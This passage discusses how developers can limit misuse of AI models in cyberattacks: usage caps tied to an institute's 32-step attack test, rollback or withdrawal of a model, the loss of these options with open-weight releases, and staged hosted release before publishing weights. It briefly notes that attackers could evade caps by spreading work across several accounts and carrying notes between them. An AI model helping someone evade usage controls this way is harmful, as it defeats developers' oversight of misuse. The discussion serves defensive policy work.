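Limits on use could reduce the gain from larger budgets. No model had finished the Institute's 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap below that on each customer's suspicious security work would have hindered those runs. But attackers could spread the work over several accounts and carry their notes from one to the next, and honest security testers need long runs too. As a last resort, the developer can reverse an update or withdraw the model, but this becomes harder once many businesses depend on it, and it wouldn't stop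 anyone from using stolen weights.

A developer loses almost all of these options once it releases an open-weight model, because it can't recall the copies or see how people use them. It can still warn defenders. Anthropic, for example, plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons and share ideas for early detection with policymakers, which would help no matter which model an attacker used.

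An open-weight developer therefore has to choose, before release, a margin that covers every scaffold, tool and round of fine-tuning that people will apply for as long as the weights remain useful. The developer can reduce the guesswork by first offering the model through a hosted service for some months, watching what customers build with it, and repeating the tests with their best methods before publishing the weights.
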